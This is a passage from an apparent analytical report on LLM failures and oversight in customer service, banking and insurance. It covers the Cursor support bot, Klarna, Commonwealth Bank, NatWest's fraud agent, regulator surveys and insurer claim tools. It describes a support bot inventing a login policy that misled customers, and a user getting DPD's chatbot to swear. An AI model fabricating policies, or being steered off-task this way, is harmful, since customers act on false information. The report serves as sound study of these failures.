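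Liability may do little to make firms careful about small losses, because most customers would give up before getting their money back. Moffatt needed a screenshot, months of emails and a tribunal case to recover $650.88, and got a decision 15 months after buying the tickets.

### Cursor's invented login policy

The best-documented fabrication by a customer-service LLM involves Cursor, a coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere. In April 2025 users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customers who contacted support received an email from "Sam" that described the logouts as expected behaviour under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email presented "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

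Anysphere had no such policy, and Sam was a bot. After the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, co-founder Michael Truell acknowledged an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Anysphere did not name the model behind Sam. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database lists the model's maker as an unknown LLM developer, and an invented policy in fluent English is consistent with an LLM.

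Users reported cancelling their subscriptions, though nobody has published a count. Some presumably cancelled because they worked on several computers and believed the policy was real. Like Moffatt, they would have made a wrong decision because of a wrong output. Others may have learned the truth and left because they disliked being misled by a bot with a human name. News reports do not separate the two groups, and Anysphere did not answer Fortune's questions.

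Giving the bot the company's own documents probably would not have helped, because Anysphere was still investigating the bug and had no document explaining the logouts. The bot should have said that the company did not yet know the cause. To handle such cases, a support bot needs either instructions to admit this or a way to pass the question to an employee. The invented policy was believable because many software companies limit the number of devices per account, and customers could check it only by asking support again.

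Anysphere continued to use AI for support after the incident. In December 2025, Truell said that an internal AI help desk was handling 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). This figure comes from the company itself. Wrong answers should do less damage in an internal help desk than in customer support, because employees can ask a colleague.

### Mistakes that customers can see

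The most widely shared chatbot failures are often among the least harmful. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, tried to trace a parcel using the chatbot on the website of DPD, a delivery company. The chatbot could not find the parcel or connect him to a person, so he amused himself by getting it to swear and write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. The company did not name the model, but it was almost certainly an LLM, since it could write a poem on request.

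DPD was embarrassed, but no customer acted on the poem. Beauchamp also could not get help with his parcel, a more ordinary failure that would not have made the news by itself. McDonald's got similar publicity when it tried automated order-taking at its drive-throughs, which it dropped after three years. Ivanova mentions bacon on an ice cream and an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets, but does not say what kind of software was responsible. A customer notices 260 McNuggets at once and can refuse to pay, whereas Moffatt had already flown before learning that the refund was in doubt.

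### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

A firm can also misjudge how much work a system will take over. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot that triaged incoming calls on its customer enquiries line. The bank claimed the bot had already reduced incoming calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI*.

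The Finance Sector Union disputed this. Its own account, *WIN*, reports that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, after the bank refused to be open about call volumes. The bank withdrew the cuts in August, a few weeks after announcing them.

A bank spokesperson told Information Age (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*) that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised and let the 45 employees choose between staying, moving to another role and leaving with a payment. The spokesperson's statement does not mention call volumes, but the union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that a rise in calls would last for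 months. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which summarises an Australian Financial Review report, also says the bank conceded that workloads had increased.

It is therefore fairly clear that the bank underestimated how many staff it needed. The voice bot may still have worked, because it could have removed 2,000 calls a week while customers made more than 2,000 new ones. The union also accused the bank of using AI as a cover for cutting costs, which the bank's admission neither supports nor refutes. None of these reports identifies the software behind the voice bot, so we don't know whether it was an LLM.

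Even a real saving of 2,000 calls would have been small. The bank's contact centre takes about 50,000 phone calls a day, according to Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*. If that was also roughly true in 2025, then:

- calls in a five-day week: 50,000 × 5 = 250,000
- claimed reduction: 2,000 ÷ 250,000 = 0.8%
- calls saved per role cut: 2,000 ÷ 45 = 44 a week, or about nine a day

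A rise in demand of less than 1% would have cancelled the claimed reduction in calls. Nine calls a day is also a light load compared with the average of about 21 per employee implied by Information Age's figure of 2,400 contact centre staff. These figures come from different years and may count different things, and the 45 employees may have handled unusually long calls. But the claimed reduction looks like weak grounds for 45 redundancies even if the bank measured it correctly.

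The bank has since expanded its use of AI. It had launched a generative AI chatbot for customers in late 2024, and by July 2026 it had moved to a new platform built with Microsoft, which handles more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month. The platform first works out what a customer wants and then chooses how to respond:

- For questions about public information, it finds relevant passages and gives them to an LLM to write the answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.
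- For regulated matters such as a fraud dispute, it follows a fixed procedure.
- If the customer's words suggest that they are vulnerable, it passes them to an employee with a summary of the conversation.

This design should prevent some of the failures described above, because it allows free-form answers only to questions where a source exists. The bank reports that 84.6% of customers' self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were "resolved end to end" within the messaging channel. This is good evidence that the system can handle many requests without staff, but weaker evidence that its answers are right. Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada would probably have counted as resolved, because Moffatt got a clear answer and bought a ticket. A customer who gives up might also count, depending on how the bank defines "resolved".

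### Klarna and "lower quality"

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, became the most prominent example of a firm replacing service staff with AI. In early 2024 it launched an assistant that used an OpenAI LLM, and it soon claimed that the assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. Klarna had also stopped hiring, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that AI could already do every job that people do.

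In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Ivanova's article describes a pilot with two freelance agents, though many outlets reported a reversal. A spokesperson told her that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and would still not replace most employees who left. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* points out that customers could already reach human agents employed by outside contractors, so the new hiring partly moved this work into the company.

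Siemiatkowski did not explain how quality had fallen, and others offered their own explanations. Gizmodo's *Klarna hiring back human help after going all in on AI* described the assistant as doing the work of "700 really bad agents". The head of a security company told Goldman that Klarna had changed course after complaints about hallucinations. Klarna has not said so, and the best outside evidence suggests otherwise. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the assistant in 2024 and found it underwhelming but free of hallucinations. It recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person, so he called it a filter in front of customer support.

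Orosz's test was one person's experience, but it suggests what "lower quality" may have meant. An assistant that only repeats help pages rarely misleads anyone, but it is little help to a customer whose problem those pages don't cover. Klarna has published no measurements that would show whether this was the main problem.

After the headlines, Siemiatkowski insisted that Klarna was giving AI more work, not less. He said in an interview in OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* that the assistant handled about 1.3 million errands a month, equal to the work of about 800 people. GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that in November 2025 he raised the figure to 853 full-time agents and put the savings at $60 million. These are the company's own numbers, and they measure volume and cost. Siemiatkowski had blamed the drop in quality on too much attention to cost, so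 rising savings can't show that quality has recovered.

Klarna has also kept its promise to hire people, on a small scale. By February 2026 it was recruiting enthusiastic customers to work from home for a few hours at a time, much as Uber drivers do. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, Siemiatkowski told a podcast that satisfaction scores for these agents were "through the roof" but gave no figures. He also denied that anyone at Klarna had lost their job to the assistant, saying the company had used fewer outside contractors and not replaced people who left. His denial may be accurate for Klarna's own staff, but it leaves out the contractors' employees who used to do the work.

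His current plan is for AI to handle simple requests and support human agents, whose service he described to Charter as "VIP treatment". Klarna announced a personal assistant that can find and buy products for the user in *From returns to restaurant bookings*, a press release of 17 November 2026. It is separate from the customer-service assistant, and people could only join a waiting list when it was announced. A wrong output from an assistant that makes purchases can cost money directly, without the customer first having to act on it.

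### What the surveys on rehiring measured

The surveys support a narrower claim than the one commentators often cite them for, which is that Klarna and Commonwealth Bank are part of a wave of firms that regret replacing staff.

Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in 2025. It found that 39% had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of those executives believed they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies, or about 21% of all respondents (0.39 × 0.55). Wrong decisions could mean cutting too many people or cutting the wrong ones, and executives who regretted redundancies did not necessarily rehire anyone. Orgvue also has a commercial interest in the idea that firms plan their workforces badly.

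The research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced their number of agents because of AI. In February 2026 it predicted that half of the companies that had cut service staff for this reason would rehire by 2027, often under different job titles. This is a forecast about a minority of firms, though news articles sometimes treat it as a finding. If it held for Gartner's sample, about 32 of the 321 would rehire.

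Ivanova's article on Klarna relies on another survey, in which IBM asked 2,000 chief executives about their AI projects. They reported that one in four projects had delivered the expected return. The survey covered AI projects in general, so it has little to do with customer service, and a project can fall short of its expected return without making service worse. None of these surveys measured whether customers got better or worse answers after a firm cut its staff.

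### When staff get suggestions

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both now use AI to help their remaining agents as well as to answer customers directly. The evidence for using AI to help agents is much better. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a large software company. The company introduced an assistant built on an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation, from before ChatGPT. The assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies that only the agent could see, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them.

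The study covered live use but was not a full randomised trial. The company gave agents access at different times, so the researchers could compare changes among agents who had the assistant with changes over the same months among those who did not yet have it. That makes the study stronger than a before-and-after comparison, though it could still mislead if managers gave early access to teams that were about to improve anyway.

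Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more, and the quality of their work improved. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a manager.

The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly, as measured by the share of problems they resolved and by customers' ratings. One likely reason is that the assistant was trained on the conversations of the company's top performers, so its suggestions could help beginners adopt their habits but offered experts little that was new. The experts may also have sometimes accepted a suggestion that was worse than what they would have written. A firm that looked only at the average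 would miss this loss, which matters because the best agents usually take the hardest cases.

The study included no check of which suggestions were wrong, so it can't show how often agents passed errors on to customers. This matters most for beginners. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, the least experienced radiologists lost the most accuracy when the advice was wrong. New support agents may likewise benefit most from good suggestions but be least able to recognise an invented policy. The 30% gain therefore depends on how accurate the assistant is. A newer model would probably make fewer errors than one from the GPT-3 generation, but if a company changes its products or refund rules without updating the assistant's documents, its newest staff could still give customers the wrong answer.

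## What do banks and financial firms report?

Banks and brokers regularly tell their supervisors how much they use LLMs, but they publish much less about what the LLMs get wrong. Most of the evidence therefore comes from surveys in which firms describe their own systems. The most detailed account of a single system covers a fraud agent built at the British bank NatWest. It reports tests with simulated customers and bank staff but no results from live use.

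### Where LLMs enter financial decisions

Much of the AI used in finance is not an LLM. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers. Of the AI uses these firms reported, 32% used gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees, and 10% used transformer-based models, the family that includes LLMs.

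LLMs mostly handle the reading and writing around such calculations. Among US brokerage firms, the top use of generative AI is summarising documents and extracting facts from them, according to FINRA's *GenAI*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees these firms. A wrong output matters more in some places than in others, and firms differ in who checks it, but the usual arrangement is roughly this:

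| Use | What a wrong output could change | Who normally checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a loan applicant's file | Whether the bank lends, and at what price | Credit officer |
| Review of a money-laundering alert | Whether the bank reports the customer or closes the alert | Compliance investigator |
| Assistant for a financial adviser | Which product the adviser recommends | Adviser |
| Summary of company reports | Which shares or bonds a fund buys | Analyst or fund manager |
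| Sorting of fraud reports | How soon the right team can stop a payment | Team that receives the case |
| Direct answers to customers | What customers do with their own money | Only the customer |

Checking a summary takes time and omissions are hard to spot, as with drafts of patient messages. If an LLM leaves an existing debt out of a loan summary, the credit officer may approve a loan they would have refused after reading the full file.

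Firms are also starting to use AI agents, programs that carry out several steps by themselves, such as looking up an account and then changing it. An agent can act on a wrong output before anyone has read it. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes agents that FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore. Some talk to customers or work through fraud checks, and others monitor money-laundering alerts or execute trades.

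### What the surveys counted

In the 2024 UK survey, foundation models (large general-purpose models, including LLMs) made up 17% of the AI uses that firms reported. Firms also rated the "materiality" of each use, based on its size (such as the number of customers affected) and its importance to business decisions and the firm's finances. They rated 71% of foundation model uses as low, 17% as medium and 12% as high. High-materiality uses of foundation models were therefore about 2% of all reported AI uses (0.17 × 0.12).

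That figure counts systems, so a chatbot with a million users counts the same as a tool used by three lawyers. A firm could also rate a use as low even if an error would badly hurt one customer, because one customer's loss hardly affects the firm's finances.

Agents had become common by the fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that 86% of firms used AI; the share was 75% in 2024. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Financial Times reporting, 80% of the firms had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% is roughly two firms. Fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades within a year.

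A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, seems to contradict this. It found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Both results could be right if most firms let agents take small steps unprompted but keep important decisions for staff. Neither figure measures how often employees check an agent's work.

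UK firms now also buy more of their important AI from other companies. In 2024, outside suppliers provided about a third of all AI uses and about a third of high-materiality ones. The high-materiality share has since risen to 53% (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms in the 2026 survey said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网. A bank that relies on those assurances may not notice when an update changes how its LLM summarises a file.

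The largest survey, reported in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), asked 352 financial firms, 146 AI suppliers and 130 regulators which of 22 risks worried them. It ran from October 2025 to January 2026. Among the financial firms, 70% chose "model hallucinations and unreliable outputs", second only to data privacy at 74%, and 55% chose the loss of human oversight.

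The 70% is the share of firms that worry about fabrications, not the share that have found them in their own systems. The two can differ because firms can worry about errors they have never seen and can miss errors that happen every day. Participation was voluntary, and 37% of the financial firms had about 50 employees or fewer, so the results are a poor guide to large banks.

In the US, a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The figure is from FINRA's latest annual oversight report, published on 7 December 2026 and summarised in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA warns that agents can stray beyond their intended task and compound fabricated information, because each step builds on the one before. Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 98% of the time.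 If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it completes the whole task correctly only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). A firm that tested each step separately would see a 2% error rate and could easily miss that 18% of whole tasks fail.

The core question of the House of Commons Treasury Committee's January 2026 report was whether supervisors are doing enough, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. The committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

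The committee had also heard from Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation. Dojan's *Gen AI hallucination a 'core problem'* reports her argument that an LLM treats a statement as true if it has been repeated often enough, and can therefore spread wrong information much faster than people do in conversation. Her argument is a reason to expect errors at banks, but it doesn't show that any bank has made one.

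### NatWest's fraud agent

When a customer reports missing money, the bank must decide which team should handle the case. British banks generally call it fraud if the customer did not authorise the payment, a scam if someone tricked the customer into making it, and a dispute if the customer disagrees with a seller. A customer who reaches the wrong team has to explain everything again, while the money may be moving on to other accounts.

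Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, describe an LLM agent they built at NatWest to sort these cases. The customer explains the problem in a chat, and the agent asks follow-up questions, following instructions that include the bank's policies. It then summarises the facts and labels the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. A second LLM agent looks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop and, if it finds any, directs them to another channel, such as a specialist phone line. Filters screen the customer's messages for manipulation and the agent's replies for fabrications.

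NatWest had no labelled chats to test the agent on, so the researchers used simulated users. They gave an LLM the transcript of a real phone call and the transaction details, and had it play that customer. They ran about 3,000 cases with five models and compared the accuracy of the labels with that of the bank's older automated phone menu. Claude Sonnet 3 improved on the menu by 20.0% and GPT-5, the newest model tested, by 30.6% (95% confidence interval 27.1% to 33.9%). GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored too close to GPT-5 to tell which of the three is best. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since.

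These are gains over the phone menu, and the paper gives no accuracy for either system. It also leaves unclear whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. Suppose the menu labelled 50% of cases correctly, which is an invented figure:

- A relative gain of 30.6% would raise this to 65.3%, leaving about 35% of customers with the wrong label.
- A gain of 30.6 percentage points would raise it to 80.6%, leaving about 19%.

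When the bank's own specialists played the customers, the average gain was only 16.0%. The specialists tested the agent over several rounds, so part of the difference may come from early versions that the team later improved. The simulated customers may also have been too easy. They drew on past phone calls, whereas someone who has just lost their savings may leave out the most important fact or tell the story in the wrong order.

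The agent's safety is less certain than its advantage over the menu. It recognised more than 90% of the cases it should have handed over, so it may still have missed almost one in ten. This test used set trigger phrases, which a frightened customer might never say. The specialists also judged whether conversations complied with the rules. The pass rate exceeded a threshold of 75–80%, but that threshold would allow up to a quarter of conversations to fail.

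GPT-4.1 also graded conversations. It agreed with human graders 79% to 92% of the time on content, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and on whether the customer would feel frustrated. Random yes-or-no answers would agree 50% of the time. NatWest therefore can't rely on automated grading to find out whether the agent upsets people, and Atreya and colleagues suggest that people may need to check emotionally sensitive cases.

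The paper calls the agent "deployed" in one place and suitable for deployment in another, but reports no results from real customers. Every model and the specialists did better with the agent than with the phone menu, so some improvement in live use is likely, but its size is unknown.

### Public chatbots and money questions

Many people take financial questions to AI instead of their bank. Estimates of how many people in the UK use AI for financial advice range from one in six to a half, according to The Guardian's article on the Which? test of public chatbots. One of the test's 40 questions contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The annual limit for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both overlooked the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

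This question tested whether an assistant would notice a user's error, which many benchmarks don't test because their questions rarely contain errors. People who ask for advice often misunderstand the rules, and an assistant that accepts their mistaken assumptions will give advice that makes sense only if those assumptions are true. In other answers, ChatGPT wrongly said that most EU countries require visitors to have travel insurance. ChatGPT and Perplexity also listed the free government service for tax refunds alongside companies that charge a fee. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.1, then its latest model, was its most accurate yet. It has since released several newer models.

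The test is good evidence that public chatbots gave bad advice in 2025, but weak evidence about the systems banks run. A bank can give its LLM the current tax rules and the customer's records, and its other software can block a deposit above the limit whatever the chatbot said. Bank customers also have more protection. The FCA told The Guardian that the Financial Ombudsman Service and the compensation scheme cover regulated advice from authorised firms but not advice from general-purpose AI tools.

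Public chatbots may also advise people differently depending on their race or gender. OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Inconsistent and Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds* describes a study by researchers at the University of Georgia and the University of Rome, in which seven chatbots' recommendations varied significantly with these traits. The OECD entry is AI-generated and gives no figures for the size of the differences. A bank whose assistant behaved this way might be breaking discrimination law without noticing, since about two-thirds of financial firms in the Cambridge survey did not monitor their AI for bias.

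### Is it enough to check every output?

Some regulators think banks rely too heavily on human review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think overseeing individual outputs is not enough. They think a bank must make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would have done before using generative AI.

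This view is reasonable because trained physicians missed many of the errors in LLM drafts and advice in the experiments described earlier, and bank staff may do no better. A person who sees one file at a time also can't detect a pattern. If an LLM leaves out the same kind of debt in one file in fifty, each credit officer may see a few odd cases a year and suspect nothing. Someone who compares a thousand summaries with the original files would probably find the fault.

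UK law already puts responsibility on the firm and its managers. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) quotes the FCA's chief data officer, who said the regulator would apply two existing sets of rules to AI agents. The senior managers regime makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good outcomes for ordinary customers. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026, left both unchanged. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that the review predicts staff will gradually move from doing tasks to setting limits for AI agents and overseeing the results. If that happens, fewer people will read each output.

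Firms are less likely than regulators to think that they should carry the responsibility. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed it mainly on the financial firm, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of AI suppliers. Firms and suppliers most often preferred to decide case by case. This suits a bank that has bought an LLM it doesn't fully understand, but a customer who receives a wrong answer can't be expected to work out which company caused it.

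Human review can stop an error before it does harm, so even a reviewer who misses half the errors is worth having when a mistake is serious and hard to reverse. In an invented example, a bank's LLM summarises 10,000 money-laundering alerts, and 2% of the summaries omit a fact that should change the decision. Investigators check every summary, catching 100 of these 200 errors and missing the other 100. The bank then reinvestigates 500 randomly chosen alerts from scratch and finds about five of the missed errors. It can now estimate that review fails in about 1% of cases and correct the LLM's instructions, but about 95 errors are still in the files. If the bank had relied on the sample alone, there would be about 190.

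FINRA's guidance recommends human review and keeping records of each prompt, each output and the model version used. FINRA also keeps a person involved in all its own AI tools, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Expands Use of GenAI*, but this policy doesn't prove that the reviewers catch errors. Its latest report suggests giving AI agents narrow access to the firm's systems, with no ability to trade, make payments or change accounts, and deciding in advance who can shut them down. These limits reduce the harm an agent can do even if nobody notices its mistake.

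Shaw (2026) reports in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few US advisory firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI. At firms without them, it may be unclear whether anyone is supposed to check an AI's output.

### Why are so few errors on record?

Public accounts of actual LLM errors at banks are scarce. FINRA's guidance describes what could go wrong, and the main findings of the UK and Cambridge surveys cover uses, controls and perceived risks but don't count mistakes. Complaint rulings may not help much either, because an ombudsman has to establish that the bank gave wrong information but not whether an LLM wrote it. Similarly, the tribunal in the Air Canada case never learned what kind of software the chatbot was.

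Low stakes probably explain much of the lack of reported failures up to 2024, when firms rated only 12% of their foundation model uses as highly material. An employee who gets a bad meeting summary corrects or ignores it, and nobody reports it. This explanation has become weaker as firms have moved on to agents and customer-facing systems. In the Cambridge survey, 74% of financial firms were at least piloting AI-powered customer support, where wrong answers reach customers directly.

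Good controls may also have prevented some harm. In 2024, 84% of the UK firms using AI had someone accountable for it, and more than half had at least nine governance measures. The reluctance to give agents much autonomy in 2026 also suggests caution. But these figures don't measure whether the controls work, and a bank that relies on its supplier's assurances has little basis for claiming that its own controls are effective.

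Confidentiality hides some errors. The UK survey published only anonymous, aggregated results, and Cambridge promised its respondents confidentiality. Supervisors may therefore know more than they publish. The FCA drew partly on its supervisory work for the examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Firms have little reason to volunteer more, and they rarely mention AI incidents in their securities filings.

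Banks probably also fail to notice many LLM errors, because these get lost among routine corrections. Banks reverse charges, reopen alerts and transfer misdirected customers every day, and did so long before they had LLMs. Unless staff record the cause, a case that an LLM sent to the wrong team looks the same as one that a person or a phone menu sent there. Some firms may be unable to trace the cause even if they try. FINRA warns that an agent's many steps can make its results hard to explain. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of large financial institutions found it difficult to measure the value of their AI. Its errors are unlikely to be easier to measure, because someone has to find them first.

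## What is known about LLMs in insurance decisions?

Wrong decisions should be easier to find at an insurer than at a bank, because a customer whose claim fails normally gets a written refusal and can appeal. The results of these appeals don't measure AI error rates, although critics of US health insurers often quote them as if they did. The two best-known disputes, over UnitedHealth's nH Predict and Cigna's PxDx, also concern software that is not known to be an LLM. Public accounts of newer AI claims tools mostly describe how much faster the work has become.

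### How a claim moves through an insurer

A claim asks the insurer to pay for something that has already happened, such as a blood test or storm damage to a roof. A request for prior approval, which US insurers call prior authorization, asks whether the insurer will pay for treatment the patient has not yet had. Both follow roughly the same path:

| Step | What software can do | What a wrong output could cause |
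|---|---|---|
| Intake | Read the forms and sort the documents | The claim goes to the wrong team or loses a page |
| Summary | Condense medical records or a damage report | The reviewer never sees a fact that supports the claim |
| Coverage check | Compare the claim with the policy or a list of accepted treatments | A covered treatment looks excluded |
| Recommendation | Suggest payment, refusal or a closer look | The reviewer refuses a valid claim or pays an invalid one |
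| Letter | Draft the explanation | The customer gets a wrong reason and contests the wrong point |

An LLM could help with every step of an insurance decision, while older rules and statistical models mostly help with the coverage check and the recommendation. A wrong refusal after treatment leaves the patient with a bill, but one made before treatment can leave them without care.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

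nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which reviews such stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's Medicare insurance. naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in 2020. The tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. That sounds like a statistical prediction model, and naviHealth was using it years before insurers had LLMs to deploy.

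The company's own account of the process is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026):

1. nH Predict estimates the length of the stay, the amount of therapy and how far the patient is likely to recover, among other things.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimates to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing whether the stay is still medically necessary.
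3. On each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records. Coordinators can extend coverage but cannot refuse it.
4. If the coordinator cannot establish that the stay is still necessary, a physician called a medical director reviews the case and decides.

UnitedHealth says its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse coverage. The patients and families suing the company allege that it used nH Predict in place of physicians.

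Even by UnitedHealth's account, the estimate influences when someone asks whether coverage should end. If it is too short, the patient is reviewed sooner, and each review is another chance for coverage to be refused. Medical directors could therefore end more stays than they would have with a later schedule, even if they judged each case without looking at the estimate.

Reporters at the health news site STAT found evidence of stronger influence. The Online Journalism Awards summary of their investigation, *Denied by AI*, reports that naviHealth set an overall target to keep stays within 1% of the projected days, and that employees faced dismissal if they strayed from the projections. UnitedHealth had told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide.

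A 1% target leaves little room for clinical judgment. If a team has 100 patients with projected stays of 20 days each, the projected total is 2,000 days and the team can exceed it by 20. Two patients who each need ten extra days use up that allowance. For a third such patient, the coordinator must miss the target or find other patients who can leave earlier than projected.

Such a target would also make it hard to check the tool. If staff end stays on the predicted day, the predictions look accurate even for patients who needed another week.

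The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is better evidence about the combined change than about the algorithm alone, because UnitedHealth brought in a new reviewing company, new staff and the algorithm together. The figure also doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

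### Where the UnitedHealth case stands

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover the care he received after its refusal and confirms that he had appealed. The parties still dispute whether nH Predict caused the refusal.

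The families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members paid too much for their insurance because nH Predict replaced the promised review.

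The families could therefore win without proving that any patient needed more care. UnitedHealth could still win if some of its refusals were medically wrong, so neither verdict would show how often nH Predict is wrong.

The documents in the UnitedHealth case may be more informative than the verdict. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over material on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company assessed and paid the staff who used it. The court did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code. The plaintiffs may therefore learn a lot about how much staff relied on the estimates, but less about how accurate the estimates were.

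As of September 2026, the court had not decided whether nH Predict determines coverage and had not certified a class, which would let the families sue on behalf of other members. In May, magistrate judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and called for the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September shows that Elkins asked both sides to propose new deadlines. She also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from challenging a price filed with a regulator. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

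### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is simpler than nH Predict. It checks each test or treatment on a claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. Cigna adopted PxDx more than a decade ago, before LLMs, and the published descriptions fit a rule-based program.

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, described the system together with The Capitol Forum, using internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. When the procedure and diagnosis did not match, the software marked the claim for refusal and a medical director signed it off in a batch with others. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

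- total physician time: 300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours
- time needed at five minutes per claim: 300,000 × 5 minutes = 25,000 hours

Five minutes is an invented figure for a brief look at the patient's file. Alan Muney, who led the team that built PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that manual review would have required hiring many more medical directors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It says PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims that have the right diagnosis codes, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It also disputed that doctors refuse claims without examining them, but would not explain further. In court, Cigna argued that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge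 gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

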